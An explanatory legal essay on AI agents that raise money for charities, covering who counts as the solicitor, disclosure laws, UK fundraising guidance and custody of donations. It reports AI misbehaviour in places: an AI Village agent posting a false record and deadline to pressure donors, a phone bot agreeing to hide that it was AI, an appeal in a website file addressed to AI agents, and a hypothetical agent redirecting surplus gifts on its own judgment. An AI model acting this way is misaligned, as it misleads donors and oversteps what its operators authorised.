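When a charity does its own fundraising, its trustees are accountable for it. The Charity Commission's *Charity fundraising* (2026), a guide to trustees' duties, says they remain accountable after delegating the work. It advises them to set out in writing what the delegate can and cannot do and when the delegate must report back. This is good advice for running an AI agent, although the guide lists trustees, employees, volunteers and the charity's trading subsidiary as possible delegates, and mentions AI only as a tool for writing fundraising content.

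The Charities Act 1992 regulates professional fundraisers. The Commission's guide describes them as people or companies paid more than £10 a day or £1,000 a year to raise money for a charity. The Act also covers businesses whose main activity is soliciting or otherwise procuring money for charitable purposes. A professional fundraiser must have a written agreement with the charity before starting, and the charity must monitor how the agreement works in practice.

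In June 2026, the Charity Commission and Fundraising Regulator published *Raising money for charity*, a guide for volunteers. It was the first guidance for the public that the two regulators had issued together, according to Civil Society's *Regulators issue joint fundraising guidance for members of the public* (2026). Under the guidance, volunteers raise money "on behalf of" a charity if it asked or instructed them to, and "in aid of" a charity if they do so on their own initiative. The Fundraising Regulator oversees only appeals made on behalf of a charity. Volunteers are responsible for appeals in aid of a charity and should say that the charity is not, though the Charity Commission can still make sure that the money goes where donors were told it would.

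The guidance also recommends naming the charity from the start, setting a target and an end date, and making sure donors can get in touch with questions. The law firm Withers, in *Charity Commission and Fundraising Regulator publish joint guidance* (2026), called the guidance useful practical information that did not change the regulatory position.

By this test, the AI Village's JustGiving page for Malaria Consortium was an appeal in aid of the charity, which had not agreed to it. AI Digest was, in effect, the volunteer. Zosia's appeal is less clear-cut because Ben Cohen, the runner, was also a trustee of Dogs for Good. A man who decides on his own initiative to run a marathon for a charity is raising money in its aid. But if the charity had asked Cohen to run, the Fundraising Regulator's code would have applied to the appeal, and so to the agent's messages.

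### Why the agent is not the solicitor

When an AI agent asks for money, most lawyers would probably say that the operator is the solicitor, because only a person can solicit and software is not a person.

The statutes strongly support the claim that software isn't a person. Every entry in the three American lists is a human being or some kind of organisation, and in English statutes "person" also includes companies and other bodies. The filing rules rest on the same assumption. An agent could fill in New York's application, but it could not commit perjury if the answers were false. One state law, mentioned in Venable's handout, required professional solicitors to provide fingerprints.

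It is less certain that only persons can solicit. California defines a solicitation as a kind of request without specifying who makes it, so there could conceivably be a solicitation with no solicitor. New York's wording leaves less room for this, because someone who tells an AI agent to raise money is requesting it indirectly, through a medium, much as they would by letter.

Concluding that the operator is the fundraiser is harder to justify than concluding that the agent is not, because the vendor that built the agent, the charity that benefits and the developer of the model are also legal persons. In New York, a professional fund raiser includes anyone who, by contract and for pay, "assists in connection with a charitable solicitation". Read literally, that would cover Anthropic when Claude writes the emails, and also the charity's internet provider, though no sensible regulator would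 go that far. New York does exempt people who merely print and mail an appeal, but an agent that composes the appeal and answers donors' questions does much more than that.

Vendors of AI agents can use the same defence as fundraising platforms. GoFundMe's *Terms of Service* (2025) state that the company is a tool, does not solicit donations and does not act in any capacity that would require it to register as a professional fundraiser. GoFundMe's users write the appeals and send them to their friends, so the defence would be less convincing from a company whose software does both.

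The operator may also never have wanted to raise money. Someone might tell an agent to keep a community website online, and the agent, short of money for hosting, might post an appeal for a charitable fund that doesn't exist. The operator would not have requested donations in any ordinary sense, even indirectly. New York's criminal penalty for unregistered fundraisers requires wilfulness, which would be hard to show until the operator found the appeal and left it up.

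Treating the operator as the solicitor also removes some people from the register. A New York firm with 50 telephone fundraisers has to register itself and each fundraiser, and the individual registrations cost $4,000 in total. If it replaces the fundraisers with one AI agent, only the firm's registration remains. The individual register helps a state notice a dishonest caller who moves from one firm to another. The state has no equivalent register for a misleading script or a badly configured agent that several firms use in succession.

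Neither the California Attorney General's *Commercial Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes*, last updated in November 2026, nor the official British guidance for volunteers mentions AI. Who counts as the fundraiser therefore depends on how well wording written for people and companies fits each arrangement.

### Five arrangements

A charity that runs its own agent is the easiest case. If a hospice pays for a model subscription and sets an agent to email its past donors, the hospice is soliciting and must register wherever those emails trigger a registration requirement. It has no paid fundraiser, because the subscription is an ordinary expense like the telephone bill. California law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires a charity to "establish and exercise control" over fundraising done for its benefit, so the hospice cannot plead that the agent acted alone.

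Now suppose the hospice pays a vendor $1,500 a month instead. In California, a vendor charging a flat fee can still be a commercial fundraiser, the more heavily regulated category, because the state's attorney general says commercial fundraisers may charge either a flat fee or a percentage. The category depends on whether the vendor solicits. If its AI agent only drafts emails for hospice staff to send, the vendor is fundraising counsel, and it need not register while its total income from such work is $25,000 a year or less. One client paying $18,000 a year leaves it exempt, but a second paying the same amount would bring its income to $36,000 and require it to register. If the agent writes to donors itself, the vendor appears to be a commercial fundraiser and to need the $25,000 bond.

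Many products fall somewhere between these two. Version2 chooses what to send from material the institution has approved, so one could reasonably say either that the institution is soliciting with rented software or that the vendor is soliciting under the institution's name. A useful test is who can change what the agent says. The hospice is probably the solicitor if it can do this from its own settings page, but if it has to ask the vendor's engineers, the vendor is much more like a call centre.

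A vendor's position is worse if it is paid a percentage of donations. My AIngel's *Amplify your fundraising with AI* invites supporters to train a free "Guardian AIngel", an AI character that raises money for their chosen causes around the clock. The company behind it is Agentic Tech LLC, of Atlanta, and the model is Claude. The page advertises that 85% of every donation reaches the charity, but it doesn't break down the rest, which is $15 on a $100 gift. A card fee at the rate Every.org's donors pay would account for $2.50 of that, leaving $12.50 unexplained.

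If Agentic Tech's fee is a percentage of the donations, it cannot be fundraising counsel in California. It would be a commercial fundraiser, unless it fell under the state's separate rules for fundraising platforms. The page says that funds go directly to charities, but never holding the money wouldn't exempt a company that is paid to solicit. Agentic Tech could reply that the solicitor is the volunteer, who trains the character, chooses the cause and supplies the story. But the company runs the agent and would be the one earning money from it, so a regulator would have good reason to start with the company.

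British law may matter more to My AIngel, because its page displays the logos of 23 well-known British charities under the words "Fundraising for charities like these". That phrase does not show whether any of them has agreed. If the company kept the full 15%, it would pass the £1,000 threshold once British donors had given about £6,700 in a year. It would then probably need a written agreement with each charity it raised money for.

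A hobbyist takes no pay and so cannot be a paid fundraiser in any of the three states, but may still have to register. North Dakota defines a charitable organisation as a "person" that solicits for a charitable purpose, and its definition of a person includes an individual. On a literal reading, a retired engineer in Fargo whose agent raises money for an animal shelter is therefore a charitable organisation. The state exempts some community projects that use only "volunteer unpaid fundraisers". The agent is unpaid, but it is hardly a volunteer. If the operator is the fundraiser, however, the engineer is the only one involved and may be able to use the exemption. The position is simpler for a hobbyist in Leeds, who would be raising money in aid of a charity and personally responsible for the appeal.

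The AI Village's agents also chose the charity themselves, which makes the solicitor's duties harder to perform but does not change who the solicitor is. California's statute prohibits telling people that part of their gifts will go to a charity unless the charity has consented in writing. The attorney general's summary describes this rule only as it affects one charity raising money for another, so it is unclear whether the rule applies to a private operator. The statute also does not require consent for appeals that meet its conditions for fundraising platforms. An agent that builds its own page and collects donations in a crypto wallet probably would not qualify.

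In California, a paid operator would also have to give the state the charity's name ten working days before the campaign begins, so an agent could not lawfully choose a charity and start asking for donations the next day. The British guidance warns against choosing the charity after raising the money, because the charity may be unable to accept it. An agent that writes to a charity for permission may misread the reply, as the Village's agents misread Heifer International's, so the operator should read any letter of consent personally.

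### Appeals addressed to AI agents

In February 2026 Anna's Archive, a search engine for pirated books and papers, asked AI agents for money in its llms.txt file, which describes a website to AI systems. The site invited the reader to donate "if you have access to payment methods or are capable of human persuasion". UK Fundraising's *AI and fundraising* (2026) described this as the first known fundraising request written for agents and reported that it stayed online for only a few days.

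California's definition covers an invitation to give money and does not specify who must receive the invitation. New York's covers indirect requests, which plainly include the suggestion that a model should persuade a human. North Dakota's is harder to satisfy because software is not a member of the public, but it includes written requests published through a medium available to the public, and anyone could have opened the file. The appeal was probably a solicitation in form in all three states, provided its purpose was charitable. The same is probably true of the Village agents' posts on websites for other agents.

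A private message to a single agent would be harder to decide in North Dakota. The best argument that the law covers it is that the message reaches the account holder through the agent, and the account holder owns the money and is a member of the public. If the law didn't cover it, a fundraiser could avoid registration by writing to people's agents instead of to the people themselves.

UK Fundraising called the publisher a charity. Anna's Archive describes itself as a non-profit project to preserve the world's books and make them available to everyone, but courts in several countries have ordered internet providers to block it for copyright infringement. An English court would be unlikely to accept a purpose as charitable if it depends on breaking the law. Under the American definitions, however, a claimed purpose can be enough. North Dakota's definition covers educational and cultural purposes,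 "either actual or purported", and New York's covers anyone purporting to be philanthropic. This wording prevents a fake charity from escaping the rules by proving that it has no charitable purpose. The quoted line mentions no purpose, so its status would depend on how the rest of the file described the project. A state would struggle to enforce the rule against the site's anonymous operators.

Transforming Cleft's *donation guide for AI agents*, from September 2026, takes a more cautious approach. It tells an agent to use it when a donor wants to give to Transforming Cleft, and to prepare a draft donation for the donor to authorise. Used this way, the guide is closer to payment instructions than to an appeal. But it also applies when a donor wants to support a cause that matches one of the charity's campaigns, so someone who asks an assistant how to help children born with a cleft could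 hear about this charity before any other. In New York, that might well be an indirect request for a contribution, made by the charity.

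## What donors must be told

Suppose a donor in Ohio gets an email from "Grace", who asks for $50 to help a hospice replace twelve beds. The hospice needs only two. The email also omits that Grace is an AI agent and that the company behind the email keeps 15% of every gift. Correcting one of these three faults would not correct the others. For example, disclosing that Grace is an AI agent would not correct the number of beds.

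American and British law both prohibit lying about the cause, whether a person or a machine writes the appeal. Britain and many American states also make paid fundraisers identify themselves. Neither country has a general law requiring an AI agent that asks for a gift to disclose that it is a machine, but the European Union has had one since August 2026.

### What American states can make a fundraiser say

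In the 1970s the village of Schaumburg, Illinois, refused permits to door-to-door charities that spent less than 75% of their receipts on "charitable purposes", which excluded salaries and fundraising costs. An environmental group that paid canvassers to talk to residents could not meet this requirement and sued. In Village of Schaumburg v. Citizens for a Better Environment (1980), the US Supreme Court ruled for the group. It reasoned that the First Amendment protects requests for money because they usually come with information and argument. It also found that high costs don't prove fraud, because a group may pay canvassers to inform people. The village could instead punish false statements and make charities disclose their finances.

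North Carolina limited paid fundraisers' fees and required them to tell potential donors, before asking for money, what share of their receipts they had passed on to charities over the previous year. The Supreme Court struck down both rules in Riley v. National Federation of the Blind of North Carolina (1988). It reasoned that compelling someone to state a fact burdens speech much as compelling an opinion does, and that fundraisers would have had to begin with the figure most likely to make a donor end the conversation. The Court noted that the state could instead publish fundraisers' financial reports itself and prosecute those who lied.

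*Riley* left states room to require some disclosures. In a footnote, the Court accepted that a state may make fundraisers disclose that they are professionals. It also noted that another North Carolina rule, which nobody had challenged, required fundraisers to reveal the charity's share if a donor asked. An agent can comply with the second kind of rule only if its operator has given it the right figure. Otherwise, the agent may well make up a percentage, which the donor has no easy way to check.

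English law requires many of the disclosures that *Riley* bars American states from requiring. Under the Charities Act 1992, a professional fundraiser must state which charity will benefit, how its fee is calculated, and the actual or estimated amount. If Grace's company emailed a donor in Leeds, it would have to mention the 15%.

A charity could use *Riley* to challenge a law that made agents identify themselves as machines. The state would compare this disclosure to the one about professional status, since both are short, factual and about who is speaking. The charity would compare it to the percentage disclosure and argue that the state was forcing it to begin with the fact most likely to put donors off. The state has the better argument if the law requires only a line at the top of the message and a truthful answer to anyone who asks. A long warning about the dangers of AI would be much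 harder to defend.

### Laws that make a machine identify itself

Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people in the state about the bot's artificial identity. The ban applies when the aim is to deceive them about a message's content and so get them to buy or sell something or to influence their vote. Anyone who discloses the bot avoids liability. *AB 410* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill to widen the law, summarises these rules.

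The law probably does not cover an ordinary appeal for donations, because a gift is neither a purchase nor a vote. It could cover an agent that sells T-shirts for a food bank, or one that sells dog horoscopes, as Zosia did, if the operator hid that the agent was an AI. The law also requires intent to mislead, and an operator who never considered whether the agent would pass for human had no such intent.

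The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have closed both gaps. It would have required any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human to identify itself at first contact and to answer truthfully when asked, with a civil penalty of $1,000 per violation. If each message counted as a violation, an operator whose agent sent undisclosed appeals to 300 Californians could have owed $300,000. A committee shelved the bill in August 2025, and it had not advanced by July 2026.

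The bill originally placed these duties on the bot itself. The committee's amendments moved them to the person using the bot, whom a prosecutor can sue. An instruction to disclose may not be enough, because the analysis also describes a *Wired* test in which a Bland AI phone bot, instructed to disclose that it was AI, readily agreed to keep this from a patient.

Newer state laws mostly deal with other uses. Maine's 2025 law covers chatbots that could mislead consumers in trade and commerce, and a charity would argue that asking for a gift is neither. Laws that New York and California passed the same year cover companion chatbots, which people talk to for friendship, and would rarely apply to a fundraiser.

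The European rule is far broader. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026 and applies to providers, those who develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it into use under their own name. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret it to mean that an agent that may deal with people must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. The second fact is probably more useful to donors, because it helps them find someone who can return their money.

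Under the guidelines, an AI label at the top of an email counts as disclosure, but a line in the terms and conditions, the word "assistant" or a remark that a system "uses LLMs" does not. One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, with reminders in riskier settings, such as conversations with elderly people. The provider can skip the notice only if the average person in the likely audience would have almost no doubt that they are dealing with a machine.

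By this standard, the AI Village's agents did well at disclosing that they were AI agents but were inconsistent about naming AI Digest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed both in its forum post. Updates on the same forum from Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) carried the "bot" label in the account name and the signature "AI Village Agent", but did not mention AI Digest. The AI Village donation page on Every.org described "a community of AI agents" and did not mention AI Digest either. The project name is a reasonable clue for donors willing to search, but a legal complaint has to be addressed to a person or organization.

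Article 50 did not yet apply to those appeals. If AI Digest ran another fundraiser now, it would probably be the provider, since it built the system the agents run on. The Act can apply to providers outside the EU when people there use the output. The European Commission allows for incidental or unforeseeable use, but in 2025 the agents opened their Malaria Consortium page specifically for donors in the EU. The exemption for scientific research would also be a weak defence, because it covers only systems whose sole purpose is research, and a real appeal is also meant to raise money.

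A separate part of Article 50 covers published text that informs the public about matters such as health. The organisation using the AI must label such text unless a person has reviewed it, at least checking the facts, and someone takes editorial responsibility. An agent's blog post about how malaria spreads could fall under this rule, but a message saying "please give $25" would not. The exemption no longer applies if the agent rewrites the post after the editor approves it. Individuals acting for purely personal reasons do not have this duty.

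AI systems must also add machine-readable marks to their output. According to the Irish law firm William Fry, systems already on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks may help a platform filter its content, but donors can't see them, and the Commission does not accept them as a substitute for telling people.

### The Fundraising Regulator's guidance

In Britain the nearest equivalent is the Fundraising Regulator's *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*. Foulkes (2025) described it in a December article for the accountancy firm Kreston Reeves, *New guidance for charities using Artificial Intelligence in fundraising*. The guidance makes a charity accountable for everything AI produces in its fundraising, including what its contractors' AI produces. If the hospice were in Leeds and Grace's company invented the ten extra beds, the hospice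 could not defend itself by blaming the company or its software.

The guidance calls for a person to check the accuracy, fairness and legality of AI content before the charity uses it. Where nobody is watching in real time, as with online chatbots and telephone voicebots, the charity has to monitor and audit the system instead. It should keep records of its checks in proportion to the risk, so it can justify its decisions if a donor complains.

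What a charity must disclose depends on how likely it is to mislead donors. An AI policy on its website is sometimes enough, but some messages need their own notice. Not every use needs a label, as James, a member of the regulator's board, explained at the launch (*New guidance to support charities using AI in fundraising*). If the hospice's director uses AI to tidy a letter and then signs it, the policy is probably enough. It probably isn't enough for Grace, because a donor who writes back about a dying parent will assume that a person is reading.

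The regulator followed this up twice in 2026. In September, Winyard asked everyone who advises charities on AI to build the guidance into their material (*Support and advice for fundraisers should reflect our AI guidance*). Lake (2026) took this to include fundraising agencies (*Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too*). The regulator can only encourage advisers it does not regulate, so a charity that wants its AI vendor to follow the guidance should write that into the contract.

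In an October article, Winyard contrasted two charities. In one, a member of staff checks every fact in an AI-drafted appeal and approves the final version. In the other, AI picks donors and targets them automatically, and nobody knows how it chooses. An agent that writes and sends its own appeals under close supervision falls between these two easy cases. One of the article's headings, "AI suggests, people decide", describes the first charity well, but charities usually buy agents so that people have fewer decisions to make.

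The Chartered Institute of Fundraising (CIOF), the fundraisers' professional body, does not appear to have issued formal guidance on AI. Its online collection, *AI and fundraising*, contains articles, a webinar and a report written with the University of York. Civil Society's *CIOF updates guidance for interacting with vulnerable donors* (2026) reported that the institute revised its guidance on donors in vulnerable circumstances in October 2026. Fundraisers should recognise when someone may be unable to make an informed decision, and stop asking. It is sensible to test whether an agent can do this before letting it talk to donors, because a persuasive model may still be bad at noticing when to stop.

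### Checking hundreds of messages a day

The British guidance treats AI as producing content that a person then uses, but an agent does both. If an agent sends 300 messages a day, a member of staff who spends two minutes checking each one needs ten hours. Reading Claude Opus 4.6's 187,270 comments on ClawPrint at ten seconds each would have taken 13 forty-hour weeks.

A charity could instead treat the agent as a chatbot and audit a sample of its messages, but sampling is only good at finding mistakes that recur. Suppose that three of the day's 300 messages contain a false claim and a supervisor reads 30 chosen at random. The supervisor has about a 27% chance of seeing at least one of the three. If the agent makes the same number of errors every day, the chance rises to about 80% over five days, by which time 15 people have received a false claim. The supervisor would probably miss a terrible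 message sent to only one donor.

A better approach would be to check the facts once and let the agent vary only the wording. Staff could approve a short list of claims, such as the amount raised, the deadline, the fee and what $50 buys, and ordinary software could hold back any message with a number that isn't on the list. People would read the held messages and a sample of the rest. This arguably meets the aim of the guidance, although a strict reader could object that people haven't checked every message before use. The regulator could settle this by stating whether approving the facts in advance counts as checking the content.

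### The $232 record

The AI Village made this kind of mistake in 2026. On 10 April, gemini-3-1-pro (2026), in *FINAL COUNTDOWN*, told readers of the programmers' site DEV that the agents had raised $235 from six people, beating "last year's benchmark of $232". It asked for another $15 before 2 p.m. that day to reach a new goal of $250. Two other posts by gemini-3-1-pro, *VICTORY! We Beat the $232 Benchmark for MSF!* and *WE DID IT! $232 Benchmark Crushed*, repeated the claim.

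The 2025 fundraiser raised $1,984, but the agents had mistaken the $232 on one agent's page for the total. According to AI Digest's *#rest Collaboration Showcase*, a summary by a Claude model, they had believed this for weeks when Binksmith corrected them on 14 April, day 378 of the project. gemini-3-1-pro gave both figures and admitted the "major misconception" in an updated post, *We Need ~$2,000 to Beat Last Year's AI Village Record!*

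A false statement is material if it would probably affect a reasonable donor's decision. This one was arguably not material. It concerned an old fundraiser and changed neither the need for medical care nor where the money would go. The story on the donation page also made no comparison with 2025.

But the agent put the record in its headlines because it expected the record to persuade people. *Goal Gradient in Helping Behavior* (Cryder, Loewenstein and Seltman, 2013) found that people were more willing to give as a campaign got closer to its goal. A reader might have thought $15 would complete a record-breaking effort, when the campaign had raised less than an eighth of the previous year's total. The error was therefore probably material to some donors, though not serious enough to interest a regulator. It wasn't fraud, because fraud in a case like this requires knowing deception.

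The deadline in the same post deserves at least as much attention, because a false deadline puts more pressure on a donor than a false record does. The agents raised $275 of their eventual $510 after 10 April, when the fundraiser was supposed to end. Whether they had misunderstood the schedule or AI Digest extended it, anyone who hurried to give before two o'clock had no need to. The updated post did not mention the deadline.

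As the operator and most likely solicitor, AI Digest had to make sure the false figure was corrected. Every.org and MSF had no part in the claim. Binksmith told the agents the right figure and they changed course immediately, but this did not inform readers. One of the three posts from 10 April still had the false figure on 1 May, another on 20 May and the third on 10 June. The updated post was also another appeal, asking readers to help reach the new target.

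The fundraiser had grown from $235 to $300 by the time Binksmith stepped in, so the three posts could have influenced at most $65 of gifts before then. AI Digest could have reached those donors fairly easily by having the agents correct every post containing the number, putting a note on the donation page and asking Every.org to forward a message to people who had given since the claim first appeared. The message should have offered to help with a refund, because donors should make that choice themselves, though few would ask for $15 back over this.

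### Messages nobody asked for

A truthful, properly labelled appeal can still be unlawful if the recipient didn't agree to receive it. The AI Village's rule against unsolicited outreach was stricter than American law, because the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 mainly governs commercial messages. A plain request for a gift generally isn't commercial, but an email selling charity T-shirts may be.

Telephone calls are riskier because the Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act. An agent therefore generally needs consent before it calls a mobile phone, though charities have a limited exemption for home landlines. A separate federal rule requires companies that call on a charity's behalf to say promptly which charity they represent and that they are asking for a donation.

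California also has a rule for automatic dialling machines that play recorded messages. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a natural, unrecorded voice must first name the organisation, ask whether the person wants to hear the message and warn them if the message uses an artificial voice. If the rule covers conversational agents, a person must speak before the agent does. But its wording fits a recording better than a machine that answers questions, so an operator could argue that the rule doesn't apply.

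In Britain, the Privacy and Electronic Communications Regulations 2003 normally require a charity to get consent before it sends fundraising emails or texts to individuals. Parliament created an exception in 2025, the charitable soft opt-in, for people who have supported the charity or shown an interest in its work. The exception applies only if the charity offered them a way to refuse when it collected their details and offers it again in every message.

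An agent that finds addresses online, as Claude Opus 4.5 did on GitHub, cannot use this exception, because those people never showed any interest in the charity. An agent may also lose a request to stop when it condenses its notes, and would then break the rule with its next email to that person. The charity should therefore record refusals in its email system and have the system block those addresses, even if the agent forgets them.

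### How donors respond to an AI fundraiser

British surveys suggest that people object more to AI-personalised appeals than to charities' use of AI in general. Civil Society's *Public mostly opposed to charities using AI for personalised appeals, survey finds* (2026) reports a YouGov poll of 2,097 people, in which 59% found it unacceptable for charities to use AI for personalised appeals based on past giving and 14% found it acceptable. Fewer people (45%) opposed chatbots that answer enquiries. When CharityTracker asked 3,000 adults in December 2025 about charities' use of AI in general, 36% felt positive and 27% negative, according to Civil Society's *Public attitudes split on charities’ AI use, survey finds* (2026).

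These polls measured approval, which may not predict giving. Version2's avatars, for instance, drew few opt-outs although alumni knew they were AI.

An experiment by Shi, Wang, Oh and colleagues (2020), reported in *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, gives better evidence. A chatbot with either a human-sounding identity or one labelled as a bot asked 790 people online to donate to a charity. People who believed they were talking to a human were more likely to donate. But the researchers could assign only the label at random. Belief also depended on the person, and those who took the chatbot for a human may have been more trusting and more generous to begin with.

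In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) ran a larger experiment on sales calls to more than 6,200 customers of a financial company. Telling customers beforehand that they would be talking to a chatbot cut purchases by almost 80%. The calls offered loans rather than asking for donations, and people have grown far more used to talking to AI since then, so the effect on donations today could be much smaller.

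If disclosure does reduce giving, charities have a financial reason to avoid it, so voluntary disclosure will not work very well. In an American court, a state could cite the lost gifts as proof that donors care who is asking, while a charity could use the same losses to argue that the state was making it drive donors away.

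## Who holds the donated money

Suppose the donor in Ohio gives Grace the $50. Whoever controls the money until the hospice spends it on a bed has custody of it. A payment processor may have custody for a day, a fundraising platform for six weeks, and an agent's operator until someone asks about it.

Holding donated money brings stricter duties than asking for it because more can go wrong. Donors misled by an appeal can get their money back if it is still in an account, but there may be nothing left to return if the holder has spent it, mixed it with other money or gone bankrupt.

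Custody alone can make a paid business a commercial fundraiser in California. Adler & Colvin list the exceptions, which include insured banks, escrow agents and "caging companies", businesses that open a charity's post and bank the cheques in an account that only the charity controls. A vendor whose AI agent processes gifts could try to qualify for the same exception as caging companies by letting the agent pay money into the charity's account but never out of it.

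### Using a gift for its stated purpose

Money given for a stated charitable purpose has to go to that purpose. California's version of the rule, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17510.8*, creates a fiduciary relationship between a donor and "any person soliciting on behalf of a charity". A fiduciary must put the other party's interests before their own. When the charity or the fundraiser accepts the gift, that creates a charitable trust, and both must use the money for the purposes declared in the appeal.

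The fiduciary relationship therefore begins when someone asks for money, before anyone has paid, and it binds volunteers as well as paid fundraisers. It probably also binds an operator whom the charity never asked for help. Such an operator might argue that their agent was not soliciting "on behalf of" the charity, but the section is only meant to restate existing trust law, under which people who collect money for a charitable purpose generally hold it on trust, with or without the charity's permission.

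Suppose an agent asks for $600 to heat an animal shelter's kennels and raises $840. It calculates that a wildlife hospital would do more good with the extra $240 and sends it there. The calculation may be correct, but the donors gave to heat kennels, and the operator is now responsible for a breach of trust. The agent could have avoided this by including one sentence in the appeal about what would happen to any surplus.

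Because the appeal states the purpose of the gift, an agent that improvises its messages also sets the terms of a trust. If it tells one donor that her gift will buy mosquito nets and another that his will pay a nurse, the charity may be bound by both promises without knowing about either. The California Attorney General's regulations address this problem on fundraising platforms. A platform that lets donors or fundraisers choose how the money will be used must warn donors that the charity may spend it on something else, unless the charity has approved the appeal or agreed to follow such choices.

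### Whether trustees can leave spending to software

The charity's own trustees might also want an agent to decide how to spend donations. In England and Wales, the Trustee Act 2000 lets the trustees of a charitable trust delegate only a few functions, mainly carrying out decisions they have already made, investing, and raising funds. The trustees could therefore have an agent pay grants to 30 families they had chosen, but they could not let it choose the families. Directors of charitable companies follow their company's articles, which may let them delegate more.

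The Act also refers to authorising a "person", and software isn't one. The trustees can use an AI agent as they would use a spreadsheet, but its decisions then count as their own. This could matter after a loss, because trustees who choose and supervise a human delegate with proper care are not liable for the delegate's mistakes. Read literally, the Act gives them no such protection when they use software. However, a court might well ask in both cases whether the trustees took reasonable care, which would make the difference small.

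Most American charities are corporations. California lets a charity's board delegate management to "any person or persons" as long as the board keeps ultimate direction. Directors may generally rely on reports from employees, professional advisers and committees that they reasonably trust. Neither rule mentions software, so a director who approves a grant on an AI agent's recommendation should have an employee check and sign the recommendation.

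Reasonable care mostly means limiting how much money the agent can lose before someone checks. Suppose a food bank lets an agent repay volunteers for petrol. If its bank caps the agent's payments at £40 each and £400 a month, the food bank can lose at most £400 a month. The treasurer should compare the bank statement with the volunteers' receipts and ignore the agent's summary, since agents' notes about money have been unreliable.

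### Three ways to hold gifts

An agent can send donors to a page that pays the charity, collect donations in its operator's account and forward them, or receive them in its own crypto wallet.

| | Page that pays the charity | Operator's account | Wallet only the agent controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could take the money | The platform, if it holds gifts on the way | The operator, and the agent if it has the login | The agent, and anyone who steals the keys or tricks the agent |
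| Who could freeze it | The platform, the payment processor, a bank or a court | The bank or payment company, or a court | Usually nobody, though some token issuers can |
| What records exist | Gifts, fees, payouts and receipts | A bank statement and the agent's log | A public list of transfers between addresses, without names or reasons |
| Who should replace missing money | The platform | The operator | The operator, if anyone can find them |

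The AI Village used donation pages that pay the charity for both of its fundraisers, so even if its agents had invented donors, they could not have spent the gifts. An agent can still send donors to somebody else's page if it copies the web address wrongly or a scammer persuades it to change the address, so the operator should click the link from time to time to check where it leads.

An operator's account is riskier even if the operator is honest. Suppose 40 people give $15 each, and the $600 goes into an account that already holds $300 of the operator's money. The operator's $750 rent goes out the next morning, leaving $150. The operator has unintentionally spent $450 of the donors' money, and the agent's transfer to the charity will bounce. A separate account would have prevented this and given the charity a statement it could check line by line.

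An agent rarely has sole control of a wallet. The keys are stored on a computer, and whoever runs the computer can usually copy them. Engineers can build hardware that hides the keys even from its owner, but then nobody can recover the money if the agent breaks down. An agent could lose the keys when it condenses its notes. The developer could also withdraw the model, leaving donations in a publicly visible wallet that nobody can open.

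### Who can open an account to receive money

An agent can't open a bank account in its own name. American banks must collect an individual customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. For a company or charity, they must identify at least one human who controls it. Payment companies such as PayPal and Stripe run similar checks and need a person or organisation they can identify. PayPal's American personal accounts are for adults, while Stripe serves charities and businesses, including sole traders.

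Fundraising platforms are easier for agents to use because they mainly need to verify whoever receives the money. An Every.org page could therefore carry the name claude.opus.46.model, and a JustGiving page the name "Claude Sonnet", while the money went to established charities. If a platform such as GoFundMe pays the organiser instead, a human has to provide identity documents and a bank account. Someone who lends an agent their passport to pass this check becomes the account holder, even if they never look at the account again.

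Websites also commonly restrict automated use, usually to stop data scrapers and fake accounts. The checkbox that stopped Claude 3.5 Sonnet on JustGiving is one such restriction. An operator who evades it risks losing the page, and if the platform closes the account, it may also hold the donations in it while it investigates.

Forwarding other people's money can also require a licence, and running an unlicensed money-transmitting business is a federal crime in the United States. Federal rules define a money transmitter as someone who accepts funds from one person and sends them to another person or place, which seems to include an operator who collects gifts for a charity. The rules exempt individuals who do this infrequently and not for profit, so a hobbyist with a single appeal probably qualifies. A company that forwards gifts to a hundred charities and keeps 5% would have to register federally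 and get state licences unless another exemption applied.

The operator can't avoid these rules by pointing out that software made the transfers. In 2019 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, concluded that the owners or operators of decentralised apps, which run on a blockchain without a central administrator, could be money transmitters if the app accepted and sent value. Britain's exemption for non-professional collectors of cash for charity doesn't cover a donation page, because the page doesn't collect cash.

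### California's rules for fundraising platforms

Many solicitation laws date from a time when it was easier to identify "the parties, consent and flow of funds", according to a meeting agenda from NAAG, the association of state attorneys general (*National Charities Conference*, 2026). California was the first state to write a law for online platforms. Its legislature passed AB 488 in 2021, and the parts on consent and prompt payment took effect in January 2025 (Jeffrey, Tom and Okeani, *AB 488*, 2024).

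The law covers any person or organisation that offers a website or other online service to people in California and "performs, permits, or otherwise enables" charitable solicitation. Counsel Stack's *§ 12599.9*, which reproduces the text, lists the main activities, including naming charities that donors can give to, letting users raise money for charities, and renting out software that charities use to collect their own donations. A charity's own website is exempt, and so is a vendor that only provides technical services such as hosting or card processing.

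A platform is legally a trustee for charitable purposes. It must register under oath before it enables any solicitation, pay $625 a year and report annually on the gifts, fees and delays. It must keep donations in a separate account. The regulations define "misuse" to include borrowing from the donations or mixing them with the platform's own money, so a platform can break the law even if no money is lost.

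The law requires a platform to get a charity's written consent before using its name. For the most common kinds of online appeal, however, the platform can go ahead without consent if it uses only certain public details, such as the charity's name, address, website and tax filings, and tells donors conspicuously that the charity has not agreed. It must also remove the charity within three business days of verifying a removal request, and must not require charities to consent to appeals in order to receive the money. JustGiving's notice on the agents' Malaria Consortium page closely matches the wording that this exception requires.

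Before donors pay, the platform must disclose who legally receives the gift, why the charity might never get it, the longest it could take to arrive, any fees other than card processing, and whether the gift is tax-deductible. Even if a platform discloses all of this, an agent could still misinform donors, as the Village's agent did when it wrongly told them that their gifts went straight to MSF.

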